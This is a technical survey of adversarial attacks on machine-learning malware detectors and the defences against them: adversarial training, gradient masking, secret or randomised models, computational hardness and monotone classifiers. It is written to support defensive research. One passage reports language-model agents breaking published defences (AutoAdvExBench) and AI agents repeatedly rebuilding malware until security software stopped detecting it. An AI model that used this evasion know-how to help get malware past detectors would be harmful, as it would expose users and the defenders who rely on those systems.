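PAD-SMA's check is much better, but only against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also ran σ-binary against the main network alone, then submitted the results to the complete system. The main network missed every altered app, but the check caught 96.68% of them, so the attack succeeded 3.32% of the time. When the attack also targeted the check, its success rate rose to 94.56%. An attacker with the same lack of knowledge about the other four systems evaded them between 61.37% and 97.91% of the time.

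### More bytes than the training attack changed

σ-binary found evasions among changes that training had, in principle, covered. An attacker can also go beyond the training budget. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied this in Magika, a neural network that Google uses to identify file types. Magika isn't a malware detector, but Gmail uses it to help decide which specialised scanner should examine an attachment. If Magika mislabels a malicious PDF, the file may go to a scanner that can't recognise what is wrong with it.

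Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Changing 13 bytes made it mislabel 90% of files in seven common formats, and the altered files still worked. Nasr and colleagues then trained new versions on altered files, with a limit of 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes per file.

Each version resisted attacks that altered up to about as many bytes as it had trained on. Attacks that altered more soon succeeded almost every time. The defenders could not simply keep raising the number of bytes altered in training, because accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% at 10 bytes and to below 90% at 15, which is about 1% of what Magika reads.

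Their training was weaker than the min-max procedure in one respect, because they created the altered files by attacking Google's published model instead of the model being trained. But the attackers in this test had no access to the hardened model and had to develop their attacks on substitute models, so an attacker with full access would probably do better.

Lucas and colleagues found with raw-byte malware detectors that setting the training budget too low does not always matter this much. How protection declines beyond that budget has to be measured for each detector and type of change.

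Nasr and colleagues did not pursue adversarial training further. Instead, Gmail adopted a version of Magika that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network processes them. An attacker with large resources but no access to the key had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

### Pixels and program code

An attacker can evade a hardened detector by switching to a different type of change, without making more changes than before. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested this on AdvDA, a detector of Windows malware designed to keep up as malware evolves. AdvDA turns each program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Every month it retrains on a fixed set of older programs and 500 newly labelled ones.

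The tests used two very different attacks, PGD and MalGuise. PGD slightly changes the brightness of every pixel. It uses full knowledge of the network but doesn't check whether any program could produce the resulting image. MalGuise changes actual programs by rerouting some of their internal function calls through added code that does nothing else. It uses only the detector's score and may increase a file's size by at most 5%.

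The table gives results averaged over five months and three false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%. The PGD attack in the table could change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | PGD success | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, up to 2 levels | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
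| PGD, up to 8 levels | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, older and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on an attack worked well against that attack. Training on PGD with a limit of 2 levels reduced the success of PGD with the same limit from 100% to 3.2%, even though the final attack ran for 20 steps, four times as long as the attacks in training. Training on MalGuise with recent malware cut MalGuise's success by more than half and had almost no effect on ordinary detection.

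None of this protection carried over to the other attack. PGD still succeeded every time against the detectors trained on MalGuise. Training on PGD had no consistent effect on MalGuise's success rate, which stayed between 10.2% and 15.0% across all six PGD-trained detectors. Li and colleagues attribute this to PGD spreading small changes over the whole image while MalGuise makes concentrated changes in a few places, so training a network to resist one doesn't make it resist the other.

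The MalGuise result is more relevant to real attackers than the PGD result, because many of the images that PGD produces probably match no working program. A detector that is completely vulnerable to PGD may therefore still be hard to evade in practice. However, MalGuise evaded the undefended detector only 12.9% of the time, which left little room for improvement from training, and the results varied a lot from month to month. In the same study, MalGuise evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time, so an experiment on a detector like MalConv would show more clearly whether training on PGD helps.

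### The same code pieces, a different attacker

McFadden and colleagues tested both kinds of failure on the same detectors, using only changes that an attacker could make to a real app. Their attacker, REPLICANT, adds pieces of code from benign apps. By trial and error, it learns a general strategy for choosing which piece to add next, which it then applies to malware it hasn't seen before instead of working out a separate solution for each app.

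The detector was hardened over 15 rounds. Each round trained a new REPLICANT attacker with full access to the detector's scores, added every evasive sample the attacker produced while learning to the detector's training data, and retrained the detector. At first, new evasive samples ran out after about five rounds, so the attacker's training time was doubled every five rounds to keep the supply going.

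For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with a greedy attack from Pierazzi and colleagues, which picks the pieces of code that contribute most to lowering an app's score. Both attacks used the same capability set, so any difference in the results comes from how the attacks used it. They tested seven Android detectors, which used 10,000 Drebin features, on malware from the two years after the detectors' original training data. The table gives the average attack success rate.

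| Attack used in training | Tested on REPLICANT | Tested on the greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT protected the detectors against both REPLICANT and the greedy attack. Training on the greedy attack left them vulnerable to REPLICANT, even though REPLICANT could make no changes that the greedy attack couldn't, because the greedy search missed many of the possible evasions during training. The linear support vector machine fared worst, and still let through almost everything from either attack after training on the greedy one.

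McFadden and colleagues credit the variety of the training samples. The greedy attack always makes the same choices against a given detector, so it reuses a small group of code pieces. REPLICANT tries many combinations while learning, and the detector trains on all the ones that work. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't isolate variety from the other differences between the attacks.

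This is the strongest evidence so far for adversarial training. The attackers had full knowledge of the hardened detectors, the changes were realistic, and the protection extended to an attack that training had not included. However, some results were weaker than the averages. The greedy attack still succeeded 51.2% of the time against one hardened neural network, HCC.

The hardening also made the detectors worse at ordinary detection. In the first month of testing, their average F1 score fell from 80.4% to 74.8%, compared with 77.3% after training on the greedy attack. The loss varied widely between models. A linear model designed to spread its weights evenly dropped from 78.7% to 60.8%. The hardest model to evade, a random forest, lost only 1.5 points, from 83.3% to 81.8%. REPLICANT succeeded against it 1.9% of the time, and the greedy attack 3.7%.

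### When the attacker gains new code

In the next experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of the code pieces. They then attacked the detectors with that same half, and again after each of five additions that together restored the full set. REPLICANT's success rate against detectors trained on it rose from 8.7% with the original half to 91.3% with the full set.

As in the FakeInstaller example, the detector probably learns not to rely on the features that the known code pieces add, while other features associated with benign apps still affect its classifications.

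When McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors on the full set, REPLICANT's success rate was only 9.9%. The detectors could therefore learn to recognise most of the altered malware from the existing features if they had seen the relevant code during training. By Maiorca and colleagues' distinction, this looks more like evasion through blind spots than mimicry of benign apps, because retraining could largely correct it.

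Training on more varied samples helped less and less as the attacker gained new code. When the attacker had only the original half of the code, detectors trained on REPLICANT let through about 41 percentage points less of its altered malware than detectors trained on the greedy attack. With the full set, REPLICANT evaded the detectors trained on the greedy attack 96.1% of the time, and those trained on REPLICANT only about 5 points less often. More variety can teach a detector about more combinations of known changes, but it gives little protection once the attacker has enough unfamiliar changes to use.

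How serious this is depends on how easily real attackers can find new code. Doubling the capability set is a large change, and a defender who collects most of the useful code pieces in advance may face a much smaller increase. But attackers can take code from any benign app, including apps released after the detector was trained, so a defender would have to keep looking for new code and repeat the hardening.

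### Three years of new malware

Detectors need regular retraining even if nobody attacks them. McFadden and colleagues followed the seven detectors for up to three years, and without updates their F1 scores averaged only 26.7% over that period. Hardening raised the average slightly, to 29.5%, perhaps because the altered samples resembled some of the variants that appeared later. Updating the ordinary detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps raised their average to 49.8%.

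The updates did almost nothing to stop REPLICANT, and they weakened detectors that had already been hardened. The table shows results for an attacker with full knowledge of the original detector.

| Training and updates | Average F1 score | REPLICANT success |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening, no updates | 26.7% | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates only | 49.8% | 98.2% |
| Hardening only | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Hardening, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9% | 19.4% |
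| Hardening, then monthly updates with altered malware | 49.0% | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates train a detector on new apps but include no altered malware, so the detector gradually loses some of what it learned during hardening. One round of hardening on each month's new malware prevented most of this loss, and the average F1 score stayed close to that of detectors given only ordinary updates.

The success rates in this experiment underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve. The attackers kept the strategies they learned in the original training period, while the detectors kept changing. In the earlier experiment, where REPLICANT could learn against the hardened detectors, it succeeded 9.9% of the time instead of 0.1%. An attacker who also kept collecting new code would probably do better still.

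## Defences that rely on attacks being hard to carry out

A low attack success rate, like REPLICANT's when it had to rely on old strategies, can mean that few evasive samples exist, or only that the attacker hasn't found them.

For a malicious vector $x$, an attacker needs a vector in $S(x)$ that the detector classifies as benign. If none exists, no attack within the threat model can succeed, whatever the attacker's knowledge or resources. Otherwise, the detector's safety depends on how hard it is to find such a vector and build a program that has it.

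How hard it is to find a feature vector that evades detection depends on what the attacker knows about the detector. Suppose an attacker can add any 20 of 1,000 features, and exactly one of the $3.4\times10^{41}$ possible combinations gets the malware past a linear detector like Drebin. An attacker who tries combinations at random has almost no chance of finding it, but one who knows the detector's weights can find it by sorting them and choosing the 20 features that most favour a benign classification.

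Defences can make attacks hard in four ways:

| What is hard for the attacker | A defence that uses it | What removes the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing an evasive vector | Hidden or misleading gradients | A search that doesn't depend on those gradients |
| Knowing the detector | A secret model, or random choices at test time | Queries, leaks and repeated attempts |
| Building a working program | Features that are awkward to change | Source code and automatic tools |
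| Paying for the attack | Query limits and frequent updates | Shared tools and cheaper skilled work |

### Misleading gradients

Gradient attacks such as PGD fail if the gradient is missing or points the wrong way, even when an evasive vector lies close by. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A detector can block gradient-based attacks by accident. Computers often store numbers to about seven significant digits, so a malware probability of 0.999999999 is rounded to exactly 1. A small change to the program then leaves the stored probability at 1, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traced zero gradients in networks trained on voting data to this kind of numerical problem, and overcame it by using a different loss function in the attack.

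Gradient masking became notorious after Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference and found that seven depended on it. Some of the seven contained a step that has no gradient, some made random choices, and others passed the image through so many steps that the gradient became too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that had no gradient with smooth approximations, averaged over the random choices, and rewrote the long calculations in a more manageable form. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

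They found no sign of masking in PGD-based adversarial training, and the network they tested still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its protection was real but limited. However, they mention earlier defences that had learned to make gradients point the wrong way. A malware detector could learn to do the same during adversarial training if the training uses gradients to search for evasions, because misleading the search lowers the training loss just as well as removing the evasions.

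*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence appears effective but later fails. The defence it examined had a spiky loss surface, which became much smoother once the attackers turned off the defence's randomness. When malware features are binary, careless rounding can also make a gradient attack fail, which partly explains why σ-binary did so much better against PAD-SMA than earlier attacks.

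Athalye and colleagues give five warning signs of masking:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack
- an attack with no limit on changes sometimes fails
- random sampling finds evasions that the gradient search missed
- a larger budget doesn't increase the success rate

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the checklist's signs of gradient obfuscation and still mask its gradients. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) makes the related point that it is hard to tell whether a defence has removed adversarial examples or only made them harder to find.

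An attacker who can change any number of pixels can turn any photograph into any other, so an unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed. An attacker who can only add features to a program may fail because no evasion exists, so that failure is not necessarily suspicious. But the attackers in PAD-SMA's original evaluation could remove many features as well as add them, so their best success rate of 16.55% with unlimited changes was a reason for suspicion.

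### Finding nearby errors in polynomial time

When features are independent, theory largely rules out making evasive vectors hard for every search method to find, whether or not it uses gradients. The concentration bound guarantees that nearby errors exist. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that an algorithm can find them in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

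Their algorithm goes through the features in order. At each one, it repeatedly fills in the remaining features at random and estimates the chance that the detector misclassifies the result. It changes the current feature if that raises the chance by enough, or if leaving the feature alone would lower it. The algorithm needs only the detector's verdicts, the true labels and random vectors from the same distribution.

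To raise the error rate from $\mu$ to $\rho$, the algorithm makes on average at most

$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

changes. With 10,000 features and a target of 99%, that is about 920 changes if the detector starts with an error rate of 50%. If it starts at 1%, the formula gives about 46,000 changes, more than there are features, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful.

Etesami and colleagues fixed this by judging each change by how much it multiplies the chance of an error, not by how much it adds. Their argument is easiest to follow for an idealised version that knows every chance exactly. The chance of an error starts at $\varepsilon$ and ends at 1, so its logarithm rises by $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ in total. Each change contributes at least $\lambda$, a threshold that the algorithm's designer chooses. Each feature left alone lowers the logarithm by at most $\lambda^2/2$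 on average. If $N$ is the number of changes, then

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[N]-\frac{n\lambda^2}{2}\le\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The best choice of $\lambda$ gives $\mathbb{E}[N]\le\sqrt{2n\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$. For 10,000 features and an error rate of 1%, this limits the average to 303 changes, which is also the existence bound for 99% of vectors. Etesami and colleagues proved that a practical version, which estimates the chances by sampling, needs at most a constant factor more changes than the existence bound.

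A polynomial-time algorithm can still take a lot of computation. If a detector errs on one vector in a million, the algorithm has to sample about a million random vectors, on average, to find one error. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do this, but one who can submit only 20 programs could not. The algorithm also has the same limits as the existence bound, since real features depend on one another and malware authors can't change them all freely.

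Etesami and colleagues also proved that some simple searches take exponentially long, including those that choose all their queries in advance and those that test only vectors close to the original. A defender who samples randomly around a malicious program and finds no evasions therefore hasn't shown that a better search would fail.

### A task where computation does protect

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, built a classification task in which limited computing power does stop the attacker. They start with any classifier that makes few errors on ordinary inputs but many on slightly altered ones. They then attach a digital signature to every input, a short code that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key.

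The new classifier checks the signature first. If the signature is invalid, the classifier reports tampering; otherwise, it classifies the input as before. An attacker who alters the input therefore needs a new valid signature, which is infeasible to forge if the signature scheme is secure.

Suppose an attacker could fool the original classifier by changing 20 bits, and the signature has 256 bits. An adversarial example for the new classifier then exists within 276 changes. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find it by trying signatures until one worked, but that could take about $10^{77}$ attempts. Against any realistic attacker, the new classifier's error rate is almost exactly the same as it is without an attack.

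Each input also has to carry its public key, so an attacker could replace the key with one of their own and sign the altered input with that. Garg and colleagues prevent this by encoding the public key with an error-correcting code, which recovers the original key unless the attacker changes more bits than the budget allows. In a second construction, the classifier must always give a verdict and can't report tampering. Attackers with limited computing power still achieve almost nothing, while those with unlimited computing power can raise the error rate to about one half.

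This is consistent with the polynomial-time attacks because those assume independent features. When features are independent, the attacker can fill in the later ones at random to learn whether changing an earlier one was useful. In Garg and colleagues' task, the signature depends on everything else in the input. Random bits almost never form a valid signature, so the attacker's estimates stay close to zero and don't show which changes are useful.

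Neither theorem applies to malware features. These features are not independent, so the efficient attack isn't guaranteed to work, but nobody has shown that their dependence hides evasions the way a signature does. Etesami and colleagues say their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for particular real distributions, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect practical tasks.

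### What cryptography has that malware detectors lack

Most encryption also relies on attacks being hard. An attacker with unlimited computing power can always break a scheme that uses a short key to protect a much longer message. People trust such schemes because their designers state which problem they assume to be hard, and often prove that breaking the scheme would mean solving that problem. The designers can also set how much computation an attacker needs by choosing the key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possibilities.

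Garg and colleagues wrote an equivalent definition for classifiers as a game. A challenger trains a classifier, draws a test input and gives it to the attacker, who may query the classifier. The attacker wins by returning an altered input that stays within the budget and gets a wrong label without triggering a tampering report. The classifier is computationally robust if no attacker with polynomial resources wins noticeably more often than the classifier mislabels unaltered inputs. Anyone who claims to have broken the defence can prove it by winning more often than that.

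They also proved, in the other direction, that if a task's inputs are easy to generate and limited computing power makes attackers weaker, the task must give rise to computational problems that are hard in typical cases, not just in rare ones. A defender who relies on attackers' limited computing power is therefore assuming that such a problem exists, and should be able to say which one.

None of the malware defences described so far rests on a stated problem of this kind. The nearest is the version of Magika that scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key. But a well-resourced attacker could evade it some of the time without the key, so the key's length doesn't determine how hard an attack is. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) considers this sort of attack on an image defence that uses a secret string of bits. The attacker knows everything except the string, treats it as random and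 optimises the attack under that uncertainty. A longer string doesn't necessarily make such an attack harder, because the attacker never has to guess it.

Signing inputs wouldn't help a malware detector either. In Garg and colleagues' task, someone other than the attacker signs the original input. A malware author creates the original program, so there is no earlier signature to check. A company could allow only programs signed by approved developers, but that would replace the detector with a list of trusted software and block every unlisted program, malicious or not.

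### Secret models and random choices

A defender can also try to keep attackers from learning how the detector works. *StratDef* (2022) does this with a moving target defence, which switches between several models so that an attacker can't easily study any one of them.

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested StratDef and several similar systems on two collections of Android apps and one of Windows programs. The attacker saw only the verdicts and didn't know it faced a moving target defence. The attack copied randomly chosen features from benign programs into a malicious one until the verdict changed, and on Android it could also remove some features. Averaged over all the defences, it succeeded 72% and 90.3% of the time on the two Android collections and 69% on the Windows programs. It evaded most defences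 within 100 to 150 queries.

These attacks altered feature vectors rather than working programs, although Rashid and Such reversed changes they judged impossible. Some defences did better than average. On one Android dataset, the attack evaded StratDef only about 20% of the time. A voting system in which a single model could decide the verdict did equally well, but it raised far more false alarms than most of the other defences.

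A secret model is also harder to replace than a secret key. The owner of a leaked key can easily generate a new one that is just as secure, but a defender whose detector leaks has to train another, which may have many of the same weaknesses. Such shared weaknesses are why attacks developed on a substitute model often work on the real one.

Defences that make random choices at test time have a different flaw, because the attacker can resubmit the same program until it evades detection. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "nag factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a randomised detector has a probability $p$ of catching a particular program each time, it catches all of $N$ submissions with probability $p^N$. At 90%, the chance of catching 20 submissions in a row is only 12%. Resubmitting a caught program doesn't help against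 a detector that always gives the same verdict, even one that misses 10% of programs.

A defender can stop an attacker from retrying the same file by storing the first verdict on it. But malware often goes to many computers, and if each makes its own random choice, a program with a 90% chance of detection will get past about 10 computers in every 100. The other 90 could still share their detections with those 10, so the harm depends on how quickly they do.

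Randomness might be worthwhile despite this drawback if it made each attempt much harder. Lucas and colleagues tested three randomised defences for images and compared each with a version that used the same random numbers every time. For two of them, the fixed version was about as robust. The third cleans an image by adding noise and then removing it, and most of its protection came from this cleaning rather than the randomness. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with random noise, 67% with fixed noise, and 83% when it alternated between just two noise patterns.

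### From an evasive vector to a working program

A malware author who finds an evasive vector also needs a program that has that vector. Defenders can make this harder by choosing features that are difficult to change, such as Gimenez and colleagues' 40 Windows features, which are hard to alter without the malware's source code.

The protection depends on who is attacking. Someone with only a compiled copy of another person's malware faces the full difficulty, but the original author can restructure the source code before compiling it. Tools also make difficult attacks routine, as Pierazzi and colleagues did for Android apps by automating the insertion of benign code.

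Large language models may make rewriting easier still. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026) cites work by Akil and colleagues (2025), who had a language model rewrite individual functions and evaded one learned detector up to 91% of the time. The 2026 paper uses such rewrites as training data for the detector, which in effect adds rewritten programs to $S(x)$. How long the benefit lasts depends on whether attackers can find kinds of rewriting missing from the training data, as happened when REPLICANT gained new pieces of code.

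Rewriting malware with language models isn't fully automatic. *LLMalMorph* (2025) used language models to rewrite the source code of ten malicious programs, from 230 to about 8,000 lines long. It separately evaluated whether the new variants still work and how much human effort it takes to deal with the models' errors. An evasion rate means little without knowing whether the variants work, and the effort required determines how many an attacker can produce.

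### The case for making attacks expensive

A defence that makes evasion harder may stop most attackers, even if a determined one can eventually get through. Criminals who can earn the same money from less protected computers have little reason to attack a hardened detector. Provable defences may not be a practical alternative, since they often require too much computation to use, according to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

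How well this works depends on which cost the defence raises. Suppose developing an attack costs $F$ dollars and each new variant costs another $c$. An attacker who makes $m$ variants pays

$$\frac{F}{m}+c$$

for each. If $F$ is \$50,000 and $c$ is \$1, a single variant costs \$50,001, but 10,000 variants cost \$6 each. A defence that raises only the development cost protects well against someone attacking once and poorly against a large criminal operation. It protects hardly at all once somebody publishes the tool, because $F$ is then close to zero for everyone else.

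Making attacks harder to develop also gives defenders more time. If an attack takes 20 days to develop and the defender updates the detector every 30 days, the attacker has at most 10 days to use it. If development took 40 days, the attack would be obsolete before it was ready. But this works only if the update removes the weakness that the attack exploits. McFadden and colleagues found that REPLICANT could evade undefended detectors almost as easily after ordinary monthly updates as before.

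### Whether AI is lowering the cost

Breaking a published defence used to take an expert. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that researchers had already broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples. Their benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, measures how well language models can do this alone. The model receives a paper and its code and must write a program that produces adversarial examples. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of image defences from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

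In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best combination of AI agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones. Progress on the real ones was fast. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of them and its later Opus 4 broke 30%, although the two were almost equal on the simplified set. Newer models would probably do better. But these are image defences, which are easier to attack than malware detectors in one respect, because the attacker doesn't have to produce a working program.

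Two reports also give direct evidence that attackers use AI to make variants. In November 2025, Google reported at least five malware families that used AI to alter themselves and hide (Geller, 2025, *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*). A later Anthropic report, on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, describes AI agents that noticed when security software had detected their malware, then changed the parts responsible and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected (Antipov, 2026, *Касперский нашёл вредонос?*). The attackers then used the rebuilt tools in real operations.

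Such a loop spares attackers much of the work that detection used to force on them. Anthropic thinks attackers could, at least in theory, adapt their tools faster than defenders can release new static detections. It says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones, and it doesn't name the security products involved. It's unclear from Antipov's account whether the agents faced an adversarially trained detector.

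Malware that evades signatures may still be easy for a learned detector to catch. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a script that the security company Huntress recovered from an attack in June 2026. An AI model had apparently written it for that one attack, so no antivirus company could have had a signature for it. But the script collected information about the network's users and computers in the usual way, so a detector that looks for this behaviour could catch it without having seen it before.

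The best evidence against a sharp change comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Of the 405 AI-linked malware samples it examined, only 12 (3%) had reached computers in real use, according to *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026). This suggests that most AI-linked malware is experimental or fails before it reaches a target. The figure may be too low, because researchers can count only the samples they have found and linked to AI, and the malware that evades detection best is the least likely to be among them.

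## Detectors that cannot be evaded by adding content

A monotone detector's malware score never falls when a feature is added or increased, so an attacker who can only add to a program cannot get detected malware past the detector. Defenses that only make attacks harder still leave evasive programs that an attacker could find.

### A detector with three features

Suppose a detector records whether an Android app calls the function that sends text messages, whether it has permission to send them, and whether it contains a login library. Ordinary training gives these features weights of 1.1, 0.8 and −0.6, and the threshold is 1.5. A malicious app with the two messaging features scores 1.9. If its author adds the login library, the score falls to 1.3 and the app passes.

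Suppose the engineers forbid negative weights, and training gives the login library a weight of 0. The app then scores 1.9 with or without the library. Even if the detector had 10,000 more features, adding all of them to the app would not lower its score.

The drawback is that nothing an app contains can now count as evidence that it is benign. A benign messaging app with a login library scored 1.3 under the ordinary weights and passed. It now scores 1.9, the same as the malware. Raising the threshold to 2 would prevent this false alarm but also let the malware through.

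### The proof

Write $x\le x'$ if every entry of $x'$ is at least as large as the same entry of $x$. A detector is monotone if $x\le x'$ always implies $f(x)\le f(x')$. Suppose an attacker starts from a detected program $P_0$ and makes $k$ changes, producing $P_1,\dots,P_k$, and that no change lowers any feature. Then

$$\varphi(P_0)\le\varphi(P_1)\le\dots\le\varphi(P_k),$$

and therefore

$$f(\varphi(P_0))\le f(\varphi(P_1))\le\dots\le f(\varphi(P_k)).$$

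The first score is above the threshold, so the last one is too. The argument holds for any number of features or changes, even if the attacker knows every weight.

High dimension therefore does not make evasion inevitable for an attacker who can only add content. The concentration theorems still guarantee nearby errors, but reaching those errors may always require changes the attacker can't make. In the coin-toss example, the attacker reached an error by turning heads into tails, so an attacker who can only turn tails into heads moves away from the errors, however many coins there are.

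The guarantee covers only malware that the detector catches before an attacker alters it. A detector that never flags anything is also monotone, so a monotone detector's practical value depends on how much malware it can catch without too many false alarms.

### Non-negative weights and constrained trees

A linear detector cannot be evaded by adding content if none of its weights are negative. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) set any negative weight to zero after each training step. Features typical of benign software end up with zero weight, but during training they still help determine how much malicious evidence the detector should require.

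The non-negative constraint was tested on a detector that looks for particular six-byte sequences in Windows files. Adding the 41 most benign-looking sequences got every malicious file past the ordinary version but none past the non-negative version. The non-negative version was less accurate on unaltered files (91.1%, compared with 95.5%), mainly because it missed more malware.

Decision trees need a different constraint. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a program opens at least 32 files, and the results determine a score. In a monotone tree, changing a result from "no" to "yes" never lowers the score. Standard software enforces this by limiting the scores allowed in each branch as the tree grows. A detector that adds up the scores of many such trees is also monotone.

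In a neural network, every layer has to be non-decreasing. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) constrained only the last layer of Grosse and colleagues' network, and a white-box attack still evaded the network every time. Added features could suppress malicious signals in the earlier layers before those signals reached the last one.

Raw bytes are a worse fit because byte values are codes, not quantities. MalConv first looks up eight numbers for each byte value, and Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2021) argue in *Mal2GCN* that this step is why non-negative weights don't make MalConv monotone. Fleshman and colleagues' non-negative MalConv missed 0.6% of altered malware because the padding after a short file slightly raised the malware score, and the added content replaced some of that padding. Kargarnovin and colleagues tested 2,000 variants of a malicious program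 with benign-looking code inserted into its source. Non-negative MalConv missed 99.92% of them, more than ordinary MalConv did.

### Which features qualify

A feature qualifies if the attacker can raise it but not lower it. Counts often qualify, but shares and histograms don't, because added content dilutes them. If 100 of the 1,000 characters in a program's readable text are the letter "x", adding 1,000 other characters leaves the count at 100 but cuts the share from 10% to 5%.

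EMBER contains histograms of this kind. Gimenez and colleagues trained monotone decision trees on EMBER's features, and these caught 73.5% of the malware after eight attacks, compared with 75.0% for ordinary trees. The constraint gave no protection because the attacks could lower some of the features.

The same problem can arise inside a detector. Kargarnovin and colleagues built one that counts the system functions and text strings used in each part of a program, then averages the counts over the parts. With non-negative weights, it detected all 2,000 of their variants, and its accuracy on ordinary files was only one point lower than without the constraint. Their argument covers only code added to existing parts of the program, so adding new parts could still dilute the average.

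In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) went through 13 categories of features for Windows programs and kept eight, some only in part. For example, they discarded the network addresses a program contacts because an attacker can easily switch to others. About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained.

Incer and colleagues had to change several features before using them. An attacker can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but can't easily obtain one, so they set the signature feature to 1 when the signature is missing. An attacker can also swap one packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) for another, which would lower one feature and raise another. They therefore replaced the separate packer features with a single one that records whether the program uses any packer. For the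 same reason, they merged the features for libraries listed in the file with those for libraries loaded while it runs.

### The cost in detection

Incer and colleagues tested their detector on 1.1 million Windows programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The monotone detector caught 61.9% of the malware on average, with a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector using all 200,000 features caught 74.6%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%.

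Incer and colleagues describe the gap of about 13 percentage points, roughly one-sixth of the ordinary detector's detection rate, as the detection given up for security. The loss probably comes partly from the discarded features and partly from the constraint, but the comparison doesn't separate the two. Incer and colleagues didn't attack either detector, so the claim of robustness depends on the proof and on their judgement of what attackers can change.

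A defender can recover most of the loss by running a monotone detector alongside an ordinary one and flagging a program if either does. In one such combination, the monotone detector caught 56% of the malware and the ordinary one raised the total to 73%, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. An attacker who adds content may get the extra 17% through, but the monotone detector still catches the 56%.

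*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reduces the drawbacks of monotonicity in another way. It requires robustness to insertions only for malicious files, whereas a monotone detector's score must not fall when content is added to any file, including a benign one. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) gives a general training method that can enforce monotonicity and other properties. The method matched or beat specialised monotone methods, although the tests involved Twitter spam and hidden cryptocurrency mining.

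### Microsoft's monotone models

Microsoft put its first monotone models into its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, citing Incer and colleagues' work. Its account, apparently written in 2019, describes three monotone models running alongside ordinary ones, with another model combining the results. Microsoft acknowledges that the monotone models catch less malware overall, but says one of them blocked malware that the others missed on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

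Many of Microsoft's examples involve digital signatures. Attackers impersonated real businesses to obtain trusted certificates, then used them to sign malware such as the LockerGoga ransomware. Signing malware can help it evade a model that treats a valid signature as evidence that a file is benign, but not a model that ignores benign features. Microsoft doesn't publish detection rates under attack, so its account is better evidence that monotone models are useful in a large product than of how robust they are.

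### A newer design for Android

Herzog and colleagues tested monotone detectors on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained on the first year, updated the detectors monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured performance over the last 30 months. Five kinds of attack could add as many as 100 pieces of benign code to each malicious app, but none evaded a monotone detector. The table compares ordinary and monotone versions of four designs. Its last column gives the success rate of a white-box attack on the ordinary version.

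| Design | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Attack success, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 100% |
| Decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 100% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 100% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 96.5% |

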